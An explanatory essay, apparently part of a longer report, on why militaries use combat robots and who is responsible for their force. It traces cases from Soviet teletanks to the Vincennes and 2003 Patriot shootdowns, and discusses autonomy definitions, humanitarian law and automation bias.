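# Why armed forces deploy combat robots, and who answers for the force they use

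## What military robots are and what it means to answer for them

A military robot is an uncrewed machine that senses and acts in the physical world, steered by a person or by software. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes robots in general as physical machines that sense their surroundings and exert physical force through actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel. Hardly any look human. Some use artificial intelligence (AI), while others follow a fixed script. Armed forces use them in the air, on land and at sea, and much of their work is carrying loads. Respekt's *Robotičtí terminátoři na Ukrajině neválčí, poslední rozhodnutí pořád dělá člověk*, a Czech magazine interview of July 2026, mentions ground robots in Ukraine that carry supplies and ammunition, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and, reportedly, hold captured ground more and more often. The disputes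 about responsibility concern the robots that use armed force.

Governments, officers and outside observers give seven main reasons for sending such robots into combat:

- to spare soldiers, which armed forces call force protection;
- to react faster than people can;
- to fight more lawfully than soldiers do;
- to make up for missing recruits;
- to keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio link between a machine and its operator;
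- to keep up with rival states;
- to have forces that do not refuse orders.

Official texts give some of these reasons. According to revised US targeting doctrine quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the reason related to jamming, that such weapons might operate where communications are poor or absent.

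### One attack, step by step

To attack a tank moving along a road behind enemy lines, a person or machine has to find an object on the road, identify it as an enemy tank, decide to attack it, fire, and assess the result. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain". The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists the parts of it that software can take over: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition over the last stretch. A machine can therefore do most of the sequence while a person still decides whether to attack.

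A person usually picks the target of a remotely operated weapon. A drone operator, for example, watches the video, judges that the shape on the road is a tank and not a bulldozer, decides to attack, releases the missile, and checks the video again to see what it hit. Software may have helped by drawing a box around the shape or keeping the camera pointed at it.

With a supervised autonomous weapon, software finds a possible target, compares it with a stored description, selects it and fires unless a human supervisor intervenes. The supervisor can veto a strike but no longer has to approve it. The value of that veto depends on how much time there is to use it, and half a second is too little for real supervision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that some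 weapons select and strike targets too fast for anyone to intervene.

If no one supervises the weapon, the person's part ends before the tank comes into view. She chooses the weapon, the area, the period and the kind of object to attack, then switches the weapon on. According to the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, she does not know specifically who or what it will strike, or exactly where and when. She still makes a decision, but it concerns a type of target in an area. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), US policy requires a person to assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, so the "human judgment" the policy asks for does not mean manual control.

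| Step | Remotely operated weapon | Supervised autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, often with help from software | Software | Software |
| Identify | Person, often with help from software | Software; the person may check | Software, using a description that people supplied |
| Decide | Person, for this target | Software selects; the person can stop it | Person, at activation only; software selects the target |
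| Fire | Person | Software, unless the person intervenes | Software |
| Assess | Person, usually through the drone's camera | Person | Person, if another sensor covers the place |

A munition that destroys itself on its target sends back no pictures of the result. Unless someone checks with another drone or a satellite, the attacking side may not learn what the munition hit, and then in practice nobody is held to account for the strike.

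Writers in English often label the three columns "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop". The labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself, because some weapons have more than one mode and a crew can switch between them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most discussions start from two definitions, one from the United States and one from the ICRC. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion of "human" from the older phrase "human operator", but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

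The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. In its description, a person activates the weapon, and sensors then measure properties of the surroundings such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. The weapon strikes when these measurements match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of object.

Neither definition mentions intelligence or novelty. The Congressional Research Service observes that the US categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. This is why old equipment can qualify. The standard example is a warship's close-in gun, which fires when its radar detects an incoming missile. A sailor can at most call it off, and the gun still qualifies because the US definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Active protection systems,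 which shoot down rockets on their way to a tank, work on the same principle.

Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether a person has selected its target. A pilot who locks a missile onto one tank, or picks one particular formation of tanks, has selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself all the way. Choosing a class, such as a model of tank or tanks in general, does not count as selecting a target. A missile that flies out to search for any radar or ship of a given type therefore counts as autonomous. Missiles of this sort, too, have been in service for decades.

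The two definitions differ on mines. The ICRC treats a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because one person lays it and another sets it off by stepping on it. The US directive does not cover mines.

Some specialists think the ICRC definition is too broad. Ondřej Rosendorf, a security researcher at the University of Hamburg, objects in Respekt that it covers systems that armies have operated for decades, and he names Shahed attack drones and, potentially, many cruise missiles. These examples support his point poorly, because the ICRC excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking onto a target that a person defined beforehand. A drone that flies itself to coordinates chosen by its crew is therefore not covered. Close-in guns would be a better example. Rosendorf would keep the term for a weapon that itself decides who is a legitimate target and whom to attack,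 and in July 2026 he knew of no evidence that anybody was using one. This is hard for outsiders to check because, as the Turkish broadcaster A News noted in November 2026, public information does not always show how far a person took part in a given attack.

So it can be true under one definition that no one has yet used an autonomous weapon, and true under another that navies have long relied on them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in its own right. There is less dispute about how armed forces have mostly used the weapons that the broad definitions cover. According to the ICRC, they have aimed them at missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person watching. Mines are the main exception. The worry now is that the range of targets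 and places is widening.

### Five senses of responsibility

Suppose a lieutenant launches a munition that circles over a road for an hour and attacks any vehicle matching the profile of a utility truck that enemy soldiers have been driving to the front. It hits a matching truck carrying a family out of the war zone. The question of who is responsible has at least five meanings, and people who seem to disagree about the answer are often answering different versions of it.

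Asking who is responsible may mean asking who or what caused the deaths. The lieutenant, the munition, the factory and the engineers who wrote the profile all did. Causing harm is not blameworthy in itself, so it makes sense to call a machine responsible in this way.

Asking who answers for a robot's use of force may mean asking who deserves blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the classical conditions for blame: the person played a causal part, made a deliberate decision, and knew or ought to have known what might follow. The lieutenant who launched the munition meets all three if she had received reports of refugees on the road. Other philosophers add that she must have had control over events once they were under way, and she had none after the launch. The chapter rejects this extra condition. A driver who knows he has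 epilepsy, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during a seizure had no control at the moment of the collision, but he did when he chose to drive. This reply applies only if someone could have foreseen the harm. Otherwise there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Blaming the munition would not close the gap, because there is no point in blaming something that cannot feel blame.

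A third meaning is duty, or role responsibility. One person's job was to find out who uses the road, and another's was to test the profile against civilian trucks. Such duties exist before anything goes wrong, and a person can fail in them even if no one gets hurt.

Criminal guilt is narrower than blame. To convict, a court has to find that a particular person committed an offence defined by law, usually with a particular state of mind such as intent. The lieutenant may have been careless enough to deserve blame and still not be guilty of a war crime.

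Finally, a state is liable for breaches of international law by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, even if no court convicts anyone. Victims may then receive money although no individual answers for the strike.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in armed conflict, determines whether the strike on the family was lawful. Three of its rules come up in nearly every argument about armed robots, and the ICRC sets out how each applies to autonomous weapons.

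Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. This is difficult because status can change. A soldier who surrenders or lies wounded gains protection within seconds, and a civilian truck is a lawful target while it takes troops to the front but not once it returns to carrying civilian cargo. Tanks and warships are easier to classify because they are military by nature and remain so.

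Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for weighing lives against advantage, but the attacker must make the comparison beforehand, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and include indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to a city's essential services.

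Precaution is the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a weapon that a person can still stop would do the job with less danger to civilians, the duty may require the attacker to use it instead of an autonomous one.

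All three rules require judgement about a particular place and moment. The operator of a remotely operated drone can make that judgement seconds before firing. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the user must judge then, for every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its use. Others date the start of an attack differently. On the ICRC's reading, the lieutenant would have had to make these judgements before launching, about every truck likely to come down the road in the next hour.

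### Does a robot serve human ends?

People also ask whether such machines do what humans want of them. The question runs together three others.

One is the engineering question of whether the machine does what its users told it to do. The U.S. Department of Defense defines a "failure" as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended or designed, and its list of causes includes coding errors, jamming, decoys and confusion between operator and machine. If the munition had mistaken a school bus for the truck in its profile, that would have been a failure. The directive notes that a weapon that never fired would carry the lowest risk. It calls for reducing the risk of failure to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, so someone has to decide how much error to accept.

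Another question is whether the users told the machine what they wanted. The lieutenant wanted to stop enemy soldiers, but the munition's instructions described the outline of a truck. Every component worked, and the munition found a truck with that outline and hit it. The same directive has a separate term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and the strike on the family's truck fits it. More accurate sensors would not have helped, because the mistake was to identify the enemy by the shape of a truck.

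Whether a weapon has done what was wanted depends on whose wishes count. If a commander wants the people of a village dead and the machine kills exactly those people, it has not malfunctioned or hit a target by accident, and by the standard of its user's wishes it has succeeded. But the villagers have wishes too, as do the citizens in whose name the commander acts, the government above him, and the operator, who may have balked at the order. Humanitarian law settles part of this question by protecting civilians and surrendering enemies whatever the user wants. However, it binds the people who give the orders, and a machine can carry out an unlawful order as precisely as a lawful one.

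## Before 2001: sparing crews and beating human reaction time

The Soviet Union sent radio-controlled tanks into battle during its Winter War against Finland, from November 1939 to March 1940. According to Popular Science's *Tale of the Teletank*, no country had used armed ground robots in combat before. The teletank, a light tank with no one inside, drove ahead, and an operator usually followed in a second, crewed tank. He could press buttons to steer the teletank and fire its machine gun or flamethrower from more than a kilometre away. The teletank sent back no pictures or sound, so he had to rely on what he could see from his own vehicle. If the radio link failed, the teletank stopped after half a minute but kept its engine running.

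This spared soldiers the most dangerous part of an attack. The flamethrower had a range of only 30 to 35 metres, so its tank had to drive almost up to the enemy position. Tank Archives' *The Last of Stalin's Robots* (2023) adds that the army used teletanks for reconnaissance, partly to uncover minefields, and lost six beyond repair. Popular Science counts two teletank battalions in the war. According to Tank Archives' more detailed account, only one fought by remote control, while the other served as an ordinary tank unit. The control equipment for a pair of tanks cost 175,000 rubles, more than the two tanks themselves at 80,000 each. It had a short range, and power lines interfered with it. In the autumn of 1941 the army ordered its remaining teletank battalion to use the machines as ordinary tanks.

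Germany built a smaller, single-use machine, the Goliath, an explosive charge on tracks that a soldier steered through a cable. The version in Oorlogsmuseum's *Participating vehicles* carried 60 kilograms of explosives at up to 10 kilometres an hour, on a cable of up to 650 metres. Beaches of Normandy Tours' *The Goliath* says it was meant to destroy tanks, break up infantry, clear mines and demolish buildings without risking soldiers' lives. Germany built 7,564 in two versions, but D-Day Overlord's *SdKfz 302 Goliath tracked mine* reports that the cables broke, the armour was thin and the machines tended to get stuck on simple natural obstacles. The National Interest's *In the 1930s Nations were Experimenting with Radio-Controlled Tanks* describes similar trouble at Sevastopol in 1942, where a Soviet engineer used six small tanks full of explosives. Two hit their targets, gunfire cut the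 control lines of two more, and anti-tank fire blew up the rest. McCafferty (2016), in *Military Robots*, a monograph by a US Army major, concludes that neither country's ground robots had a remarkable effect on the war.

With all these machines it was easy to identify who had used force, because a particular soldier had pressed the button. But a teletank operator a kilometre behind the flamethrower could see less of the target than a crew inside the tank would have. Blame depends partly on what a person knew or ought to have known, so distance could weaken the case against an operator even though he made every decision himself.

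### Drones in place of captured pilots

Saving lives was also an early American motive. In 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, had worn-out bombers converted into pilotless flying bombs, and he wrote that with machines for such work "you are saving lives at the outset". His memo appears in the preface to *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010), a history that draws on declassified documents. The programme that brought drones into regular service also had a political motive.

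In the late 1950s American U-2 spy planes photographed the Soviet Union from above 70,000 feet. In September 1959 Colonel Hal Wood, who headed reconnaissance on the Air Force staff, and his assistant discussed the risk that a U-2 pilot might fall into Soviet hands. A contractor asked about using target drones for reconnaissance instead, and by mid-April 1960 the drones' manufacturer, Ryan Aeronautical, had submitted a proposal. Two weeks later a barrage of Soviet missiles brought down a U-2. The Soviet Union captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and put him on trial. The affair filled the news for months and wrecked a summit between President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

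The first drone project after the shootdown lost its funding to a new manned spy plane, but a cheaper one went ahead. In February 1962 Ryan received just over a million dollars to modify four target drones, and the system was ready 91 days later. Its successor, the Lightning Bug, began flying over China in August 1964. A transport aircraft launched it in the air, and it came down by parachute after the mission. The first seven missions produced only two reels of film, and several drones were lost.

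When China shot down one of the drones in November 1964, the story reached the front page of the *New York Times* but caused little controversy, as the drones' sponsors had wanted. Ehrhard reports that the flight was meant to provoke Chinese air defences and record how they reacted, which shows how little US officials feared losing a drone. Cyrus Vance, a senior defence official, later said that the United States would "never again allow a Francis Gary Powers situation to develop".

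The same flights made it harder for outsiders to establish who was responsible. The drones left their base in Nationalist Chinese markings, and US officials said they were "baffled" by China's accusation. Inside the US government, the chain of responsibility was clear because the president controlled the operation and the Air Force's Strategic Air Command flew it. But with no pilot aboard, China had no prisoner to question in public. Using drones to protect pilots therefore also helps a government that wants to deny what it has done.

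It is less certain how many airmen's lives the drones saved. Ehrhard thinks they saved some, but argues that the Air Force would not have sent manned reconnaissance aircraft where the drones went, such as over Hanoi during the bombing of December 1972. If he is right, the drones mostly added missions that commanders would otherwise have judged too dangerous.

By then the idea had spread to ground warfare. In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff and former US commander in Vietnam, told an association of the Army's supporters that Americans would welcome developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". In the speech, printed as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted an automated battlefield within ten years. Sensors would find and track the enemy, computers would help evaluate the intelligence, and automated fire control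 would direct the guns. The Texas Observer (1969) wrote that the Army would need fewer foot soldiers as machines did more of the killing.

Westmoreland's main reason was efficiency. In Vietnam the Army had plenty of firepower and mobility but could not find its enemy, so it used more and more infantry to search. He said machines were permitting "economy of manpower on the battlefield", as they were in factories. He still expected to need skilled soldiers and highly mobile forces, and the system he described was meant to help commanders, who would still be in charge, make "sound and timely decisions". In 1971 Ryan's drones were armed too. McCafferty recounts that one, launched from a transport aircraft, flew at 1,000 feet towards a mock anti-aircraft radar vehicle and destroyed it with a missile. The aim was again to attack air defences without risking a pilot.

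### The arithmetic of a sea-skimming missile

Remote control moved the operator away from danger, but he still decided whether to fire. Navies and armies first had reason to let a weapon fire without waiting for a person when attacks came too fast for human reactions. The clearest case is a missile that approaches a warship just above the waves.

A ship's radar cannot detect objects far beyond the horizon. Radar waves bend slightly with the Earth's curve, so the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 times the square root of the height in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the sea, that gives 18.4 kilometres, and a missile flying at 5 metres adds another 9.2. The ship can therefore first detect the missile at about 28 kilometres. The table assumes that the ship detects it at that distance, and that an interceptor averaging 800 metres per second is meant to destroy it 8 kilometres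 from the ship.

| | Subsonic missile, 300 m/s | Supersonic missile, 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the radar horizon to impact | 93 seconds | 40 seconds |
| From the radar horizon to 8 km from the ship | 67 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Flight time of the interceptor | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time left to identify the missile, decide and launch | 57 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Time to cover the last 1.5 km, roughly the reach of a close-in gun | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

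A person waiting for a light can press a button about a quarter of a second after it comes on. Deciding whether a radar contact is hostile takes far longer, because someone has to check its transponder, compare its course with known air routes, call it on the radio and wait for an answer. A practised crew might manage part of this in 57 seconds. In 19 seconds it can do little more than accept or reject what the computer shows, and in the last two seconds a human decision comes too late.

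Better warning can also give a crew more time to decide, so automatic fire is not the only answer. A radar aircraft high above the fleet can detect a low missile much farther out than a ship can, and a subsonic missile fired from 70 kilometres away takes nearly four minutes to arrive. But a ship may be alone, the aircraft may be elsewhere, and several missiles may arrive together.

In May 1987, two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew did not respond in time, and the ship's automatic gun was on standby. The Navy reprimanded the captain, and his career ended.

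### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot work

The gun on the Stark was a Phalanx, which the US Navy introduced in 1980. One of its radars searches for approaching objects, and its computer checks whether a contact's speed lies within set limits and whether its course could lead it to hit the ship. A second radar then tracks the contact, and in automatic mode the gun fires 50 to 75 rounds a second. The radar follows both the bullets and the target, and the computer corrects the aim to close the gap between them. Phalanx does not check for a friendly identification signal. It identifies threats by how they move, so the crew must decide beforehand when automatic fire is safe. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane that was towing its practice target, but the crew ejected and survived.

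Aegis is a larger system that links a warship's radar, computers and long-range missiles. Its radar follows more than a hundred objects at once. The crew and the computer classify them by speed, height, course and the reply from each aircraft's transponder, the radio device that identifies it. Officers can also write rules in advance telling the system to treat any contact with certain characteristics as a threat. The crew chooses how much to automate, from ordering each step up to launch themselves to letting the system fire at any contact that matches a rule unless someone stops it.

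Patriot does a similar job on land, against aircraft and missiles. Its radar measures an object's path, and the software compares that path with stored descriptions of aircraft, ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars. A friendly transponder reply should prevent an attack. An operator has to approve the launch in semi-automatic mode but can only prevent it in automatic mode. Automatic mode is faster and exists mainly for ballistic missiles, which may leave a battery less than a minute to respond.

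The argument from speed is convincing for these uses because the object is already on its way, it carries no one if the classification is right, and waiting may kill the crew. But advocates sometimes apply the argument too broadly. The revised US targeting doctrine of 2026 extends it to future warfare in general, although an attacker hunting a truck on a road can often wait. Even in defence, the argument holds only if the object really is a missile.

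### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport also served military aircraft. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, an Airbus A300, and killed all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which compared the crew's reports with recordings from the ship's Aegis system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along its route while its transponder sent a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported a military code and took the plane for an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the inquiry, an operator had probably left his transponder reader pointing at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. As the airliner came closer, crew members called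 out that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although it was still climbing.

The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship sent repeated radio warnings, and he heard no reply. He also had the Stark in mind. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they heard to fit. Fogarty added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer system's information. Commander David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had looked at the same contact and judged it no threat.

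The system's design was partly at fault, because it presented correct information badly to people who had a few minutes, in a fight, to use it. The ship's large displays did not show the aircraft's altitude, so an officer had to read it from a small screen and work out from successive numbers whether the plane was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, recommended better displays.

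The shooting ended no one's career. One commander proposed a letter of censure for the officer in charge of the ship's air defence, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci declined to issue it. Rogers kept his command and later received a medal for his service as captain. The Navy had punished the captain of the Stark for failing to defend his ship in an attack fourteen months earlier, but it excused Rogers for shooting down an airliner while defending his. Officers who noticed this difference had a reason to fire early.

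### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed its two crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A British military board of inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The plane was descending towards the battery, which received no transponder reply identifying it as friendly, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed.

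The operators had about a minute to act. They believed a missile was coming at them, followed their procedures and fired in self-defence. The board criticised the software's description of such missiles, which was broad enough to cover many found around the world rather than only those Iraq might have. It also criticised training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had no direct link to a headquarters with a wider picture of the sky. If the crew had waited a little longer, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

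On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked onto him. He fired at it and hit a Patriot battery, but no one died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the shootings. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. The Army had designed this approach for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly planes in view, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to result in someone's death. The board recommended involving operators more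 and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

Neither fatal shooting led to a court martial. That seems fair to those who fired on the Tornado, because they had a minute to act and were under orders to trust a classification that turned out to be false. But the people who wrote the broad missile description, approved the training or sent the battery forward without its communications were not tried either. They had made their decisions over years and in several organisations, and none of them had chosen to fire on a Tornado.

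### Automation bias and who takes the blame

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt "automation bias". Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two thirds followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

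Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the question with a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, many participants received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

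This suggests that a short course about AI could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The study cannot establish whether this is true of soldiers, because its participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake. Trained crews are more skilled, but they have less time and must follow a procedure. More distrust of the computer would have helped the crew at the Patriot battery, but the Vincennes crew would have done better to believe theirs. Operators need an independent way to tell whether the computer is right, which a second screen fed by the same software does not provide. Those who supervise many machines at once have even less time for such a check.

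When a system of this kind fails, the person nearest to it is the easiest to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which automation had shaped what operators could see and do before anyone judged their mistakes. In the report *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), Longo expects the same result from drone swarms in disaster response unless organisations state in advance which role is responsible for what.

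The two military cases fit Elish's account only in part. The Vincennes inquiry attributed the error to the crew and found that Aegis had worked as designed, which protected the system's reputation much as she describes. But the Navy then excused the crew. In the Patriot case, the inquiries criticised the software and the training, and the operators were again not punished. Armed forces have a reason for leniency that airlines lack, since they need the next crew to be willing to fire. The families of the dead had a detailed account of what had gone wrong, but the armed forces held no individual responsible.

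## 2001 to 2011: saving soldiers' lives, and whether that makes war easier to start

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001, the U.S. Congress set a goal that a third of the aircraft meant to strike deep inside enemy territory would be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The act became law on 30 October 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). It referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so people would still operate the weapons, but from a safer place. Congress asked the defence secretary to report on the programmes by the end of January 2001.

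The idea came from John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In an interview in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he compared the American dead of the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam with the "zero combat deaths" of the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. He concluded that the country would never again permit casualties on the old scale, so the armed forces should send machines on high-risk missions. He also hoped that advanced equipment would attract recruits who wanted skills they could use in civilian jobs. Paul Hoeper, who was in charge of buying the Army's weapons, also liked the plan because vehicles without crews would not need tons of armour, so the Army could reach a distant crisis faster.

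Warner was talking as much about what voters would tolerate as about what soldiers deserved. If he was right that the prospect of casualties kept the country out of certain wars, weapons that removed the casualties would also remove that restraint.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) added $246.3 million to speed up the technology. Boeing's head, Philip Condit, told National Journal that developing uncrewed bombers and tanks would not be hard, but that paying for many of them alongside the new manned fighters would be. Drones were not obviously cheap either. The Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* put their accident rate at 100 times that of manned aircraft.

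The military missed both deadlines. In January 2006 the Pentagon cancelled the combat drone that the Air Force and Navy were developing together and put its effort into a new long-range strike aircraft, according to *Killer Drone, Dead; New Bomber Lives* (2006). In 2010 the United States had no uncrewed deep-strike aircraft in service. The Army had counted on the Future Combat System, which the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* describes as 14 manned and unmanned systems on one network. The Pentagon began cancelling the system's vehicles in 2009. In July 2012 the military's ground-robot office, RS JPO, still called itself "poised to be the lead" in meeting the 2015 goal in its *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012). Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, later conceded that the Army would fall well short. In Defense Daily's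 *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*, she calls the target "pretty aggressive" and says it proved too expensive and technically difficult.

Few people had taken the fractions literally, according to *senators love robots* (2006). But the same post quotes a 2006 Senate committee text with a more radical proposal that would make the Pentagon certify, before developing a new manned system, that an unmanned one could not do the job. Officials would then have to justify putting a person in danger instead of justifying the use of a machine.

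### Dull, dirty and dangerous

Pentagon officials wanted robots to take over work they called "dull, dirty and dangerous". Dull work is routine, such as watching a bridge for days, and dirty work involves harsh conditions, such as contaminated ground. Thomas Killion, a senior Army research official, used the phrase at a conference in 2006. The Vindicator's *U.S. MILITARY Robots take on warrior roles* reported that he wanted robots to go "where we don't want to risk our precious soldiers".

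The phrase combines several motives. A machine that watches a bridge mostly saves attention and working hours. Calling a task "dangerous" also doesn't establish whether a robot should carry a gun to do it. Defusing a bomb and storming a house can both kill a soldier, but a robot that defuses a bomb doesn't attack anyone.

Ground robots proved their value in bomb disposal. Roadside bombs caused more than 70 per cent of US casualties in Iraq, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Ellen Purdy, who directed the Pentagon's ground robotics programme, counted 120 remotely operated robots in Afghanistan and Iraq in 2001, all of them exploring caves, and nearly 6,000 by 2008 (*The Increasing Role of Robots in National Security*, 2008).

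The common models weighed 50 to 100 pounds and moved at up to about six miles an hour. A soldier watched the robot's camera feed, drove it up to a suspicious object and used its arm to work on the object. The soldier could not do this from another continent. Lieutenant Colonel Lisa Shay (2010) explains why in *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the US Naval War College. A signal relayed through a satellite 22,300 miles up takes about a quarter of a second each way. A robot moving at three feet per second therefore travels about 18 inches between sending a picture and receiving a command to stop, even if the operator reacts instantly. In a tunnel that is enough to hit the bomb. Concrete and steel also weaken the radio signal, so in towns the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot, which was safer than handling the bomb directly but still dangerous.

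Purdy says that the robots saved thousands of lives, but she does not explain where the number comes from. An estimate would have to allow for bombs that technicians could have destroyed from a distance, or disarmed by hand without being hurt. There is little doubt that the robots saved lives, though, because each robot that a bomb destroyed had gone where a person might otherwise have stood. Purdy valued the robots because they let the same number of people do more, over larger areas, but they did not reduce the need for soldiers.

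### Armed robots that never fired in combat

After soldiers got robots that could enter a building ahead of them, some wanted robots that could shoot back. The Army responded with SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Remote Direct-Action System), which was a Talon, a standard bomb-disposal robot, with a light machine gun on top. In 2004 officials expected soldiers to have it within months. Shay recounts that three reached Iraq in June 2007, and that the Army stopped the test before they had fired a shot.

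The Army never said publicly what had happened. An official of its robotics office told the magazine *Popular Mechanics* that technical issues remained and that the programme had no funding. The 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty. The manufacturer later built a successor with a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers.

A person operated SWORDS remotely, so there was no more doubt about who had used force than with a rifle. Shay, whose paper explains the machines in detail, still advised commanders not to use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan.

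One of Shay's arguments is about the law. Insurgents in both countries wore no uniforms and lived among civilians, so even a soldier on the spot had trouble telling them apart. An operator had to do it through a camera with a narrower view and lower resolution than the human eye, and because he sat close by, he also had to watch his own surroundings. Shay expected such operators to make more mistakes and kill more civilians.

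She also thought the robots would defeat the purpose of the campaign. Counterinsurgents try to win the population away from the insurgents, and Army doctrine held that this requires soldiers to use less force and accept more risk. Sending a tracked robot with a machine gun into a family's home would show the neighbourhood that the Americans would rather endanger its residents than themselves.

Her remaining argument is about the military profession's bargain with society, in which soldiers get the right to inflict harm and accept in return that they may suffer it. She writes that using an armed robot solely to avoid harm breaks this bargain. She worried about the trend because officers back from the Balkans said they had told their men every day that nothing there was worth dying for. She also cited a 2006 Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and Marines questioned in Iraq admitted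 mistreating civilians or damaging their property. She feared that distance would make such conduct easier.

Shay disputed the claim that robots save personnel. Each robot needed its own operator, and someone had to repair it, so an army with robots needed at least as many people as one without. To those who said that robots were cheaper than soldiers, she replied that the savings were worthless if the mission failed. She also rejected the comparison with Predator drones. A Predator can stay for hours above a mountain that no soldier could reach without alerting the target, while a ground robot has soldiers close behind it who could do the job themselves.

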